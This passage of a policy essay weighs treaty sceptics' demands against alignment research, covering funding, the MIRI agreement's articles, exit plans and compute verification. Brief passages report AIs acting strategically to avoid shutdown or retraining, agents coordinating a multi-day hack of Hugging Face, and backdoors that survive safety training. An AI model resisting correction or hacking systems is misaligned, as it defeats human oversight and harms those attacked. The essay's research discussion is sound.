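The claim may well be true of lobbying alone. The former Center for AI Policy employee's best guess was that about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, went to such advocacy. If technical research received between a quarter and seven-eighths of the total, it got 10 to 35 times as much. These numbers are very rough because many grants are private, and the former employee thought advocacy's share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Part of the gap comes from American tax law. Donors can't deduct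 gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't give to such groups at all.

Coefficient Giving's own figures aren't enough to test the commenter's claim, because they include no matching total for policy. Its giving to technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building together rose from $168 million to $351 million, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. The commenter would be right about this one funder only if it spent less than about $16 million on policy and advocacy in 2025.

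A funding gap alone would also be weak evidence of a double standard. A funder might spend less on governance because it gets fewer good applications, or because meeting with policymakers costs less than research that needs many AI chips. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that governance has been given a fair chance and failed.

### Whether the research is working

People inside the field have criticised alignment research severely. When it had only about 300 technical researchers, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum reviewed the main agendas and found nearly all of them inadequate. The author doubted that abstract mathematics would ever connect with real AI systems, and compared interpretability, which tries to work out how a model reaches its answers, to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe a couple of hours before somebody switched it on. They expected training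 on human ratings to break down once people could no longer judge an AI's work. They thought the most plausible plan was to use weaker AIs to help align stronger ones, but found it embarrassing that nobody had anything better.

Yet this critic was optimistic, and thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence against alignment because so few people had made a serious attempt. The LessWrong commenter used the same argument to defend governance. Anyone who accepts it for alignment should accept it for governance too, unless they can show that governments have already tried hard to reach an agreement about AI.

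Other people apply the strict standard to alignment. One reader replied to the essay that human values might be too varied and conflicting for any AI to align with them, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who think the problem is solvable. MIRI's move away from technical research suggests a similar view. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call disappointed a commenter on the Alignment Forum, who wrote that very little of it was about alignment in the strict sense of building an AI that does what its developer intended.

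Later work is more encouraging than that essay suggests. Open Philanthropy's guide describes work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Some researchers planted backdoors that survived safety training, and others then made progress on detecting or removing them. According to Coefficient Giving, by early 2025 more capable AI was making safety experiments easier, and the field mainly lacked money and skilled people, whereas it had once lacked useful lines of research. But researchers planted the flaws in the backdoor experiments on purpose, while the worst fear about superintelligence is a flaw that nobody knows about because the AI is hiding it.

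The plan of using weaker AIs to align stronger ones also depends on people's ability to judge the AIs' research. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined an AI that designs a more advanced successor, along with an alignment method far too complicated for people to check. They could ask the AI whether the method works, but they couldn't tell whether its answer was honest. The critic expected the evidence to be ambiguous, so people might have to gamble on a superhuman AI or hold back one they ought to release. The odds of such a plan working are hard to estimate, and a rule that funders support only agendas with known odds would stop most of the field. Coefficient Giving funds a range of approaches for a similar reason. Its chief executive writes that it has no single theory of change for making AI go well.

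The most capable models still misbehave. In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy wrote that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications, and that AIs sometimes acted strategically to stop people from turning them off or retraining them. Coefficient Giving also mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

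In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund research that might fail, but it thought that before people could trust a superhuman AI, they would need a reliable way to predict how it would act, or at least whether its actions would be safe enough. It noted that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, not trial and error. Funding people to draft a treaty is like funding research, while ratifying one is more like putting a finished AI in a position of trust. So a critic can consistently support unproven alignment research and still want strong evidence before governments sign a treaty. But to be consistent, the same critic should want evidence at least as strong before a company builds a superintelligence, and shouldn't object to funding more work on treaties.

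Open Philanthropy and The Alignment Project ask for roughly the following before they fund alignment research. The right-hand column applies only to Open Philanthropy's moonshots.

| | Most alignment projects | Moonshots for aligning superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Clear objectives and methods for the project | A technical proposal aimed at specific threats, such as scheming |
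| Checking | A sound experiment, or a theory that holds up in real neural networks | Some opportunity for real-world feedback |
| Odds of success | A realistic chance of finishing on time and within budget | A strong case that the central problems are tractable |
| End point | Expected results and a timeline for the project | An account of how risk would fall if every bet paid off |
| Side effects | Some thought about risks (The Alignment Project only) | No general requirement |

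## The demand for a finished treaty text and an exit plan

People who propose an AI treaty are often asked what exactly it would say. David Manheim, a policy researcher who had closely followed the negotiation of a pandemic treaty, replied in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?*. He agreed that the technical details were unclear but didn't think this was an obstacle. He argued that countries that largely share a clear goal end up with strong treaties and work out the rules along the way. In his view, before they start, they need to know only whether there is a danger that calls for joint action and whether they could verify and enforce an agreement.

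### Whether the rules have to come first

Manheim's example of failure is the pandemic treaty. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a binding agreement after Covid, but they disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, and others wanted better supply chains or more attention to animal health. By Manheim's account, they ended up with a mixture of everyone's proposals and no real commitments.

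This supports his claim that a treaty with no agreed aim will probably be weak, but it doesn't show that agreeing on an aim would make a treaty strong. The pandemic treaty also leaves each country in control of its own health system, so governments may have been unwilling to bind themselves. That unwillingness would be just as big a problem for an AI treaty.

Manheim's example of success is nuclear weapons. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war and dealt with the problem in pieces, including a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the New START treaty in 2010. The test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That treaty now has 191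 parties, though its inspection rules were still unwritten when the first countries signed it, and this is probably the best evidence for Manheim's view.

However, this took decades, and Manheim admits the world was lucky that countries built nuclear weapons slowly. The treaties also had gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea signed it and then left. The world has survived this so far, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside an agreement would be about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, a series of partial treaties is a much worse model for AI.

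Manheim's third case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put nuclear weapons under international control. He uses it as a warning against trying to impose a complete solution before negotiations begin. But the case also counts against him, because the Soviet Union's counterproposal had the same aim, preventing the production and use of nuclear weapons, and the two countries still couldn't agree on how to achieve it. They took 17 years to agree even on a partial test ban. Manheim could answer that the Soviet Union didn't really share the aim, since it was working on its own bomb. In that case, though, it is hard to tell before negotiations start whether countries share an aim or only say they do.

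One commenter replied to Manheim that countries need to know what they are negotiating about before they start, so treaty advocates should propose ideas that every party could accept. Another gave the example of free trade agreements, where governments first agree in principle that they want more trade. Each has industries it wants to protect, and nobody knows at the start what the final rules will be. Sometimes governments find after several rounds that their demands are incompatible, and the negotiations fail.

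The first commenter then explained that they had never asked for details, only for the general idea. They thought countries would refuse to discuss stopping AI development, but might accept something milder, such as a system for warning each other about signs of misalignment. This view is reasonable, but a complete draft wouldn't answer it, because the objection is that governments would reject the aim itself.

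Treaty advocates have a better reason to write a text early. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before concluding the first START treaty, and AI developers may not give governments that much time. Scher and colleagues therefore want to have measures ready for when world leaders become alarmed.

### The MIRI agreement and the draft before it

Several texts now exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to draft, would ban the development of AI systems that exceed a set limit on computing power. MIRI then wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, followed by the MIRI agreement of November 2025. Scher and colleagues republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026.

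The MIRI agreement has 15 articles. In Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence and not to permit work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the drafters treat any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Articles IV to VII limit training and set rules for tracking chips, and Articles VIII and IX restrict research.

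The later articles deal mostly with distrust. Article X covers intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. Article XI gives a country accused of cheating by another country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Article XII permits countries to use force, as a last resort, against a project to build superintelligence. A country can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but Article XV requires it to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips first.

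Scher and colleagues give a precedent for nearly every article. For example, they modeled short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention and took much of the preamble from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They say a precedent shows only that countries can do something, not that it will work. They also call their numbers guesses and leave many definitions to unwritten annexes. In the earlier draft, MIRI warned that its authors were not policymakers and didn't know international law well.

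The drafters changed a lot between the two versions:

| | Earlier draft treaty | MIRI agreement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | An International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the chemical weapons watchdog | A smaller technical body that coordinates the work of member states |
| Who decides | A council of 15 countries, usually by majority vote | The United States and China, each with a veto, and perhaps others later |
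| Restricted research | Any improvement in the methods behind the most capable models, and all AI approaches beyond machine learning | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Approved techniques | No list | A whitelist for larger training runs |
| Path to adoption | Advice against taking smaller steps first | A possible path in six stages |

The earlier draft gave five of the council's seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and filled the other ten by electing other countries. A majority could have ordered an inspection of an American or Chinese site over that government's objections. In the MIRI agreement, both countries have to consent, and they rely heavily on their own intelligence services to check on each other. This probably makes the agreement easier for them to sign, but either of them can also obstruct it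 more easily.

The research rules became narrower. The earlier version of MIRI's *Article VIII* restricted any advance that would make the most capable models better or cheaper to develop, deploy or use. The new version explicitly permits research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The whitelist lists the only techniques developers can use in training runs above 10^22 operations. Inspectors can apply it more easily than a list of forbidden techniques, which can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet.

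The six stages begin with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other confidentially about their most consequential AI systems, and test ways of checking compliance. The full agreement comes only at stage four. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, but it is a counterexample to the idea that advocates expect governments to sign a full agreement at once.

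### How readers responded to the text

Article VIII is probably the weakest part of the MIRI agreement. One LessWrong reader summarised it as setting up a committee to decide what counts as dangerous AI research, and then banning that research. A co-author replied that "we don't have good answers about what the details of Article VIII should be", and said they might spend a couple of months on it next.

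A fixed limit on training computation leaves a serious gap if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that pace held for five years, developers could reach the same capability with less than a two-hundredth of the computation, and the limit would restrict them much less.

The reader who asked about Article VIII was pleased that somebody had made a serious attempt. They suggested possible rules, such as banning a system that other researchers could copy into a different field with good results. They also worried that a committee under constant pressure to be lenient would draw a boundary that only looked strict.

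Another reader thought the limit on unmonitored chips was needlessly low. A supporter of Plan A argued that the ban would also slow alignment research, because researchers learn a lot from experimenting on capable models. The same reader noted that the text blurs the difference between needing a halt of decades and possibly needing one. Someone else objected to the word "agreement", which a co-author had described as a mostly rhetorical change from "treaty". An American expert might take it to mean a deal that the president can make alone. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and a deal passed as ordinary legislation would need 60 to get past a filibuster.

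One commenter called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked how likely countries were to accept them. An author answered that the team had no particular expertise in this area and little confidence in the specific terms. The commenter then said that their main worry was whether anyone would sign an agreement in the first place. Their first comment had already called the idea unrealistic, so this was not a new objection, though it seemed like one at first.

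When a reader reminded Manheim that MIRI had already written an example treaty, he said that such proposals wouldn't be adopted and so wouldn't determine what any actual treaty contained.

Later objections were about whether the agreement would work. Some people said countries outside it could build superintelligence anyway, and MIRI replied that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect them. In April 2026 MIRI considered whether developers could evade the restrictions by secretly spreading a training run across many places.

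Overall, readers criticised the text in detail, and there is little sign that they dismissed it. But these readers had chosen to read at least part of a document of more than fifty pages. People who had asked what a treaty would say just to end a conversation probably never opened it. MIRI later published a much shorter version, the *Summary* (2026). In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected that most people discussing Plan A would never read it and would reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring compute.

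Details are still useful to serious critics, who can find faults in a specific plan that they couldn't find in a general call to slow down. For example, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, points out that Plan A pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, AIs that were improving their own software could use roughly ten thousand times as much compute, and might become superintelligent much faster than if there had never been a deal.

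The three-part test gives a fairly clear result for the demand for a finished text. Suppose a critic rejects treaties because nobody has settled the details, but supports alignment research. Alignment research fails the same standard, since funders ask for a clear experiment, not a finished design of a safe superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that AI companies hope to have AIs do much of the alignment research, but had published no detailed plans for this. The critic could reply that a treaty binds whole countries, so vague wording can do serious damage. That is a good reason to want a finished text before ratification, but not before talks begin, because countries work out the details in negotiations.

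The charge therefore holds against this imaginary critic. It is harder to show that it applies to a real one, because Manheim doesn't name the people he was answering, and the commenter who wanted concrete terms first didn't mention alignment research.

It helps to ask critics in advance which missing detail would change their minds. The reader who worried about Article VIII had a good answer, a workable boundary between permitted and forbidden research, and wanted that detail in order to improve the proposal. If critics can't name such a detail, or get it and are no more persuaded, the missing text was never their reason for rejecting the treaty. They may have a better reason, and should argue for that instead.

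### Whether a halt needs an exit plan

Some people accept that a treaty's rules can wait but still want an exit plan, an account of when and how a halt or slowdown would end. Supporters of Plan A have complained that the MIRI agreement lacks one.

Scher and colleagues do give some conditions for lifting the halt, though they leave the exact details open to debate. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts might need to agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Lifting the halt might also require strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. World leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. But the last of the six stages, the safe creation of superintelligence, is described in a single sentence about putting the solutions into practice.

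On LessWrong, a defender of the shutdown doubted that Plan A had much more of an exit plan. The shutdown agreement creates an international body that can change the rules, and this body could judge safety cases (structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough) once people produced credible ones. The defender thought anything more specific would feel "pretty fake", because the people making the decision would know much more than anyone does now.

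A supporter of Plan A answered that if the body started approving AI development, the world would be back in something like Plan A. The supporter also thought that the MIRI agreement would substantially slow the practical safety research that could produce good safety cases, and that it was fair to say the agreement lacked a good exit plan.

The complaint about safety research seems right but incomplete. The halt is supposed to end when alignment research has succeeded, but it also stops researchers from building the more capable models they might need to study. Another reader suggested that safety researchers could ask the international body for more compute, and that independent experts could check whether they needed it. Article IV allows exemptions from the training limits for safety evaluations, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. But nobody knows whether such exemptions would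 be rare or routine, and the length of the halt could depend on how often they are granted.

Plan A's path is more detailed, but it too relies on a later judgement, since developers would build AIs more capable than top human experts only once they were very confident about alignment. The scenario puts this moment in 2040 because it has to pick a date. The ending also relies on superintelligent AIs to help with hard moral questions. When a reader asked how the AIs had become so good at philosophy, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that this might be very difficult and wished that they had thought about it more carefully. Another member admitted that the project's own shutdown scenario "trailed off" and ended ambiguously.

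A supporter of Plan A who rejected the MIRI agreement only because it leaves the final decision to a future body would be making an isolated demand for rigor, since Plan A leaves a similar decision to future experts. But the supporter on LessWrong also pointed out that Plan A uses the extra years to get safety research out of increasingly capable AIs, which the MIRI agreement mostly forbids. This is a relevant difference between the plans, whether or not Plan A's approach is wise.

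Supporters of Plan A care about this partly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. One of them said they had run several war games of a long shutdown, and that the agreement often collapsed. If it collapsed before much progress on alignment, the race would start again.

Supporters of a long halt have different ideas about what the time is for. One reader of AI 2040 wanted to use it to make people more intelligent, and so better at solving the problem. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that raising the intelligence of whole populations would take at least about 40 years, and that smarter people might also race harder. Another reader hoped that the world would become more peaceful by itself, and that in a hundred years the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Neither idea covers who would decide to end the halt, or how. An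 earlier proposal, described in *Local detours on a narrow path*, has more of an exit plan. Its 20-year moratorium would be followed by two more phases in which countries would set up a stable system of cooperation and develop safe AI.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who wants to stop AI development, thinks the lack of a plan for afterwards shouldn't prevent a stop. If your house is burning down, he argues, you put out the fire before you find out why it started, buy a smoke alarm or decide whether to turn the stove back on. He also thinks many people could agree to stop even though they have very different ideas about what AI should do in society, and that everyone should have a say in that. He would use the time during a stop mainly for social reforms, such as a right to appeal to a human when a machine makes an important decision about you.

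The analogy works well if the danger is as close as Krueger thinks. But a fire normally stays out once somebody puts it out, whereas governments would have to keep enforcing a halt, and people would lose some of the benefits of better AI while it lasted. One commenter thought it was bad policy to stop without a plan when people already used AI so much and had invested so much in it.

A tourniquet may be a better comparison. A medic puts it on before knowing exactly when to take it off, because otherwise the patient may bleed to death. But the medic also writes down the time, because a tourniquet does more damage the longer it stays on. Similarly, governments could reasonably begin a halt without knowing how it would end, as long as somebody had a duty to keep checking whether it was still needed. The MIRI agreement has a review conference every three years to check that the agreement is achieving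 its purpose, but nobody has to justify continuing the halt, and either the United States or China could veto an end to it.

The same test applies to a critic who demands an exit plan for a halt but not for alignment research. Alignment researchers don't have to explain what would happen after they succeeded, such as who would control an aligned superintelligence or how everyone else would earn a living. Scher and colleagues think that on the current path, between one and ten people might control the superintelligence. The critic can point out that a research grant runs out, whereas the MIRI agreement has unlimited duration and is backed by military force. That is a good reason for a country to ask how a halt would end before joining one, but a weaker reason to prefer continuing AI development. Governments could lift a halt that had lasted too long, but they might have no way to undo the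 creation of a superintelligence.

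## The demand for proof of verification and enforcement

A treaty with a finished text and a good exit plan would still fail if governments could quietly ignore it. Sceptics therefore ask for proof that parties could check whether the others comply (verification) and that a party that cheated would be penalised (enforcement).

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that people worried about AI should look to law rather than individual violence. A LessWrong writer replied in 2026 that international law couldn't prevent extinction either, because powerful countries disregard it whenever they want and AI chips are much harder to control than uranium. McBride and Thierer (2025) had already made a similar case in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the law and national security site Lawfare. They wrote that nations cheat when something threatens their security or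 prosperity, and they expected that an AI agreement would never bind illiberal governments, which would use American restraint to catch up.

### The record of broken treaties

The LessWrong writer argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deterred only countries that weren't very motivated to build nuclear weapons, since North Korea signed it and built them anyway. A commenter replied that North Korea was extremely motivated and still took 21 years from signing the treaty to testing a bomb, so the treaty seems to have had some effect. The delay is weak evidence, since a poor country might have needed that long without the treaty.

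In North Korea's case, verification worked better than enforcement. Scher and colleagues recount that other countries passed on intelligence about undeclared plutonium production, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. The world knew roughly what North Korea was doing. North Korea then left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued despite United Nations sanctions. MIRI notes that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might otherwise have been. If so, deterring moderately motivated countries was worth a lot.

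The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example for the sceptics. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it until the early 1990s through Biopreparat, a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. According to the LessWrong writer, Western intelligence missed it for most of that time. Because the convention has never had inspectors, Biopreparat is evidence against relying on spies and informants, not against inspections. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice any large secret AI project, partly because so many people would know about it. But many people knew something about Biopreparat, and it still took defectors, starting in 1989, to expose it.

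The writer's other main example is the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in exchange for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and no other country sent an army to stop it. A commenter answered that other countries had sent Ukraine a great deal of material support, and would probably have intervened more if they had thought the war could end humanity. The commenter also pointed out that they held back because Russia has nuclear weapons. That explanation doesn't help the case for an AI treaty, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons too. The commenter conceded that a treaty between nuclear powers with reasons to defect is a hard problem.

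Enforcement against weaker countries is easier to imagine. Scher and colleagues would try trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans before force. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. For this problem they mention some milder options, which their draft leaves out. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Or the two could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if either power left the agreement. The switches and licences would need more secure chips than companies make today, but they would at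 least make it possible to penalise a great power without going to war.

### How inspectors would check compliance

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that most relied on variants of the same measures. The MIRI agreement is fairly typical and uses the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as its unit of computing power.

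Inspectors would start with the chips that already exist. Each government would order owners to report their chips and check the reports against sales records. Other countries would check on the government with satellites, electricity data and their own spies. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a very large data centre uses as much power as a small city. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Governments could do all this now, but it would leave gaps. Using public information and looking only for large sites, the research group Epoch AI located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known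 owner.

Owners would then have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a data centre that the government had declared to the other parties. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely, but they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Article V allows 120 days to bring clusters under this supervision, although the drafters' timetable gives authorities two years to register the smallest ones. Such supervision has many precedents in arms control. Inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years of the START I treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras.

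New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories produce the main processors for AI chips, and that inspectors could track everything that leaves them. But China is building its own supply chain, and smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country by 2025, so inspectors who started today would also have to trace chips made before they began.

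Two facts partly answer the claim that chips are harder to track than uranium. A country that wants advanced chips has very few places to get them, and, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a working cluster needs a constant supply of power, whereas a nuclear warhead doesn't. The LessWrong writer is still right that satellites can detect enrichment plants but not small server clusters.

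#### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors would also have to check that nobody was training a forbidden model in a declared data centre. People could still use existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways to do this and found that the vast majority needed years of research first.

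One of the more promising ways to enforce limits on AI training is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. During training, the chips work on different data and must constantly share their results, while running a finished model requires much less communication. If inspectors slowed the connections enough, owners could still run a chatbot but couldn't efficiently train a new one. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, although better methods of training across distant sites would make it less effective.

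Another method is to check the owner's records. The owner logs everything the chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether they get the same results. If the sample matches and the logs account for nearly all the chips' time, too little time is left for a secret training run. But the inspectors would have to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

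Recent experiments show how hard it is to do without such access. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test of whether inspectors could recognise training from a data centre's electricity use. The test included five kinds of work that weren't training but had a similar pattern of power use. Each of the three detection rules misclassified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules also missed a less regular kind of real training about half the time. A country could run decoys until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously.

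Other researchers are trying to confirm what an owner has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, so this work has at least been tried on real hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre, but it would not help with undeclared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that hardware controls are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

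Under the MIRI agreement, if inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner has to turn them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same crude fallback when they judge that supervision of known chips would be technically sufficient, though they don't consider whether governments would accept it.

McBride and Thierer doubt that governments would allow inspectors in. They think monitoring would require deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which companies and states would refuse to give. They are partly right about the MIRI agreement. Its connection limits don't require anyone to reveal code, but to do a medium-sized training run, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data. A country could avoid that by not doing such runs.

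#### Watching people

Inspectors can't check the MIRI agreement's limits on research just by monitoring chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and AI tools that review a company's code. Other fields already use some of them. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the MIRI agreement, countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

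A ban on AI research is easier to verify because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the best AI. But about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. AI systems could also do much of the research by the time an agreement begins, and they are easier to copy and hide than people. In his 2025 talk, Scher had already called verifying a research ban one of the plan's big question marks.

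If one country suspects another, it can ask for a challenge inspection at short notice. Under the MIRI agreement, the suspect would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours unless the United States or China vetoed the inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that others could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do with nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, yet no member has ever demanded one. Perhaps the threat has been enough, or perhaps governments don't like making accusations they might fail to prove.

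Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Countries could start using these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal they are. The technical methods could provide much firmer evidence, but cheats will probably be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

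### What sixteen chips can do

Sceptics often argue that a cheat could use small hidden clusters instead of a large data centre. A LessWrong exchange about the MIRI agreement lets readers check this claim with arithmetic.

The reader who found the 16-chip limit for unmonitored sites too low started from the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Assuming that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and is busy half the time, the reader calculated that 16 of them would take about 1,981 years to complete such a run. The reader thought 64 chips would be a safe limit, since they would need about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

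A co-author replied that the agreement's cap on training is 10^24 operations, five hundred times lower. Developers also now train with less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second each and 50% utilization, 16 chips would reach the cap in about two years. The 16-chip limit therefore slows a hidden cluster but doesn't prevent it from breaking the cap.

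At the faster speed, clusters of different sizes would take roughly these times. The last column assumes algorithms keep improving at the historical rate of about threefold a year.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the cap of 10^24 | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 | Time to match that run after five years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 990 years | 4 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | 8 months |
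| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | 24 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | 6 hours |

With 2025 algorithms, a cheat trying to match the best models within two years would have needed to run nearly 10,000 chips, and satellites can find clusters of about that size. Scher and colleagues are unsure about finding clusters of 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100, but clusters that small would have taken over a decade to match the best models. So a single small hidden cluster would not have defeated the agreement, even though it could eventually have broken the cap.

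Many small clusters working together are a bigger threat. If a government connected 1,000 secret sites of 16 chips each without losing efficiency, it could finish the larger run in about a year. The chips would cost around $500 million at 2025 prices, which plenty of governments could afford. This would be illegal because the agreement counts connected clusters as one, but someone would still have to detect it.

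The LessWrong writer suggests that a country like Russia could avoid AI chips by spreading the training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers. A commenter asked why companies build huge data centres if this works, since training seems to need fast connections between machines. They also guessed that cheating this way might take a noticeable share of the world's ordinary processors. Neither gave a calculation, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors out of their analysis, so whether the method would work remains an open question.

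Better algorithms strengthen the sceptics' case much more. After five years of progress at the historical rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips could train a model that matches the best of 2025 in less than a month, and even 16 chips could do it in about four years. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion in general terms. They think governments could keep supervising declared chips and tracking new ones as the required amount of compute fell, but that finding hidden chips would become intractable.

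Still, researchers achieved the historical rate with billions of dollars and no fear of prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level if governments criminalized it. If progress slowed in proportion, a crude assumption, even the 10% level would stretch those five years to fifty. A single discovery could invalidate this estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the required operations about sevenfold.

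The objection about small clusters therefore depends mostly on whether a research ban would work, and the ban is what inspectors would find hardest to check. The objection gets stronger the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues claimed only that their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had implemented it in 2025, and warned that later advances could undermine it.

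### Perfect compliance and useful compliance

The LessWrong writer sets a very high standard for a treaty, requiring it to work against the most powerful and least honest governments and to keep working as algorithms improve. After rejecting treaties, the writer recommends a wider, larger and more desperate search for solutions. One commenter took this to mean a massive increase in technical safety research.

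If the commenter is right, the remedy of alignment research doesn't meet the standard. It has no proven path to success, and even if it succeeded completely, somebody would have to make sure that every developer of superintelligence used the method. A government that cheats on treaties could also skip an expensive safety procedure, and the research would give nobody the power to stop it. The writer also thinks an authoritarian state with an obedient superintelligence would be worse than extinction. An alignment method that anyone could copy would make that outcome easier to reach.

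The writer can reasonably reply that searching for solutions commits nobody to anything, while a treaty restrains the people who obey it. The writer also believes that a leaky treaty would be worse than none, but that is a separate argument. A search for solutions can include verification, though. Research on power sensors and connection limits is technical work with early results and known flaws, much like alignment research, so it would be odd to leave it out of a wider search. The writer is making an isolated demand for rigor if they consider unproven alignment research promising but treat unproven verification as a reason to stop looking. If the wider search includes both, the writer is consistent and simply pessimistic about treaties as they stand.

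The charge is weaker against McBride and Thierer, because they want the United States to stay ahead in AI and don't favour alignment research. American leadership wouldn't bind China any more than a treaty would, and they offer little evidence that it would make AI safer. But they also think people exaggerate the danger, so they don't need their alternative to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who disagrees with them should probably argue about the danger first.

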